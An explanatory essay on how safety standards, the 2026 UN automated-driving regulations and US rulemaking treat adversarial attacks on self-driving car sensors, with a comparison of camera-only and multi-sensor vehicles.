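*RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* (2026) summarizes what three standards cover. ISO 26262 addresses hardware faults and systematic software failures. ISO 21448 addresses hazards that arise without a fault, because the system's design is inadequate for the situation or people misuse it in foreseeable ways. ISO/SAE 21434 addresses cybersecurity, including threat analysis. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) gives a similar account and connects ISO 21448 with the rare situations that perception systems handle badly.

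An adversarial patch falls between these categories. Every component works as its engineers built it, so a fault analysis won't find the problem. The detector's weakness seems to fall under ISO 21448, which covers uncertainty in perception and machine-learning models, but deliberate exploitation of it seems to fall under ISO/SAE 21434. Neither standard's summary mentions sensor deception or adversarial inputs by name. If a company has separate safety and security teams, each could easily assume that the other has dealt with patches.

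Two further documents deal more directly with autonomous systems: ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), on safety and artificial intelligence in road vehicles, and UL 4600, on the safety evaluation of autonomous products. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) cites both alongside research on adversarial patches and stickers. But following either one doesn't show that a company's cars withstand adversarial inputs, so readers of its safety case should look for tests against such inputs.

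### The new UN rules for automated driving

On 24 June 2026, the UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted its first rules for fully driverless vehicles. The rules consist of two parallel texts, Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (Bennett Jones, *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026) and UN Regulation No. 185 (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). The two share technical requirements, but countries write the global regulation into their own law, while Regulation 185 lets them recognize each other's approvals.

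Both depend on a safety case. GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026) reports a Japanese co-chair's explanation that the drafts relied more on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and in-service monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. This approach leaves room for evidence about attacks, which would be hard to reduce to one standard test. It also lets the manufacturer decide, at least at first, which attacks to discuss.

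According to *The UN GTR for ADS* (2026), by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, an automated driving system must be at least as safe as a competent human driver and prevent reasonably foreseeable and preventable deaths and injuries. Missing a car because of a coloured square patch is hard to reconcile with the first requirement, because a human driver would still see the car behind the patch. It is also hard to call such patches unforeseeable after years of published attacks. An assessor could therefore demand evidence about them on safety grounds alone.

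AUTOCRYPT also describes the new rules' approach to cybersecurity as consistent with Regulation 155, so that approach may share the regulation's vague treatment of sensors. GlobalAutoRegs lists cybersecurity provisions for automated driving among the tasks of a UN group that will meet until November 2029, and reports that another group plans to submit a reference document on AI in vehicles in June 2027. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the international motoring federation (FIA) calls the new rules a beginning and not a definitive validation of the technology.

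### The United States in 2026

The United States takes part in the agreement behind the global regulation, but UN adoption doesn't make the regulation American law. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each country is expected to start its own process to adopt the rules, and must give its reasons in writing if it finds that it can't.

Two days after the UN vote, NHTSA withdrew a proposed voluntary programme for evaluating automated vehicles, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). At the end of July, it announced a three-year, $5 million project to gather data for the first national performance standards. Hunton's *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework* (2026) describes this project and an exemption that lets Zoox deploy its robotaxis commercially. The exemption covers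 parts of eight standards for equipment such as wipers, mirrors, lamps and brakes. Legal 500's *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives* (2026) reports that by November NHTSA had also proposed new lighting rules and scheduled a December workshop on automated driving. None of these descriptions includes a requirement to test how cars behave when their sensors are deceived.

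Congress has considered going further, at least for lorries. FreightWaves' *BUILD America 250 Act hands AV trucks a fed framework* describes a bill that would require manufacturers to submit a safety case, including a hazard analysis and a cybersecurity plan. A House committee approved it 62 to 2 in May 2026, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework For Commercial Motor Vehicles* (2026), whose headline overstates this as passage by the House. A broader bill on self-driving cars had cleared a vote by only 12 to 11, as Fox News' *Congress moves to set national rules for self-driving cars, overriding states* reports.

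Marc Scribner, a transport analyst quoted in Reason's *House Transportation Bill Eliminates Obscure Rule That Effectively Bans Driverless Trucks* (2026), supports safety cases because nobody yet agrees on the right performance standard or how to test it. This is also true for adversarial attacks. One concern is that safety cases let companies judge their own safety. In Land Line's *Feds pave the way for more driverless vehicles* (2026), the truckers' association OOIDA asks for "rigorous oversight, not assumptions or unverified assurances from industry". For attacks on sensors, a reasonable compromise would be for the company to write the safety argument and independent testers to try to refute it.

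### A camera-only car and a multi-sensor car

The safety case for a car with only cameras differs from the case for one that also has lidar and radar. The table compares what might protect each car.

| Attack | Camera-only car | Multi-sensor car |
|---|---|---|
| Printed patch hides a stopped car | Other frames and cameras, which record the same print | Lidar and radar, if either can trigger braking alone |
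| Altered stop sign | Map or memory of the sign | Map or memory of the sign |
| Projected pedestrian | Checks on the image itself | Lidar and radar, if they can overrule the camera |
| Laser aimed at a lidar | No lidar to attack | Cameras and radar, if either can trigger braking alone |
| Object designed to fool every sensor | As for the printed patch | No protection that tests have shown to be reliable |
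| Boxes that exploit a fault in the planner | A better planner | A better planner |

For the printed patch, the camera-only company can't claim that its cameras fail independently. If they all feed similar networks, $\beta$ could be close to 1. The company has to test the complete camera system against patches and rely on the results. The multi-sensor company can make a stronger claim, that the car still brakes when its camera misses a stopped vehicle. It can test this by deleting the camera's detections, and then, as a harder test, by feeding the system an image designed to mislead the fusion network.

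The multi-sensor car has no such advantage with the stop sign, and its lidar gives attackers another target. Letting any one sensor trigger braking protects the car from the patch, but the projected pedestrian can still stop it.

Tesla, which relies only on cameras, may have more evidence about accidents than Waymo. If each of Tesla's 1.48 million subscribers used the driver-assistance system for half an hour a day, the fleet would accumulate 300 million hours in about 13 months, enough to test a rate of one failure in 100 million hours directly. Waymo's 220 million miles amount to about 11 million hours at an average of 20 mph, which could support a rate of about one failure in 4 million hours at best. However, Tesla's drivers intervene when something goes wrong, so the company would have to work out which interventions prevented a crash. Neither company's total is evidence about attacks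 unless its cars encountered some. Whenever a company retrains its perception network, it also has to argue that the hours driven with the old one still apply.
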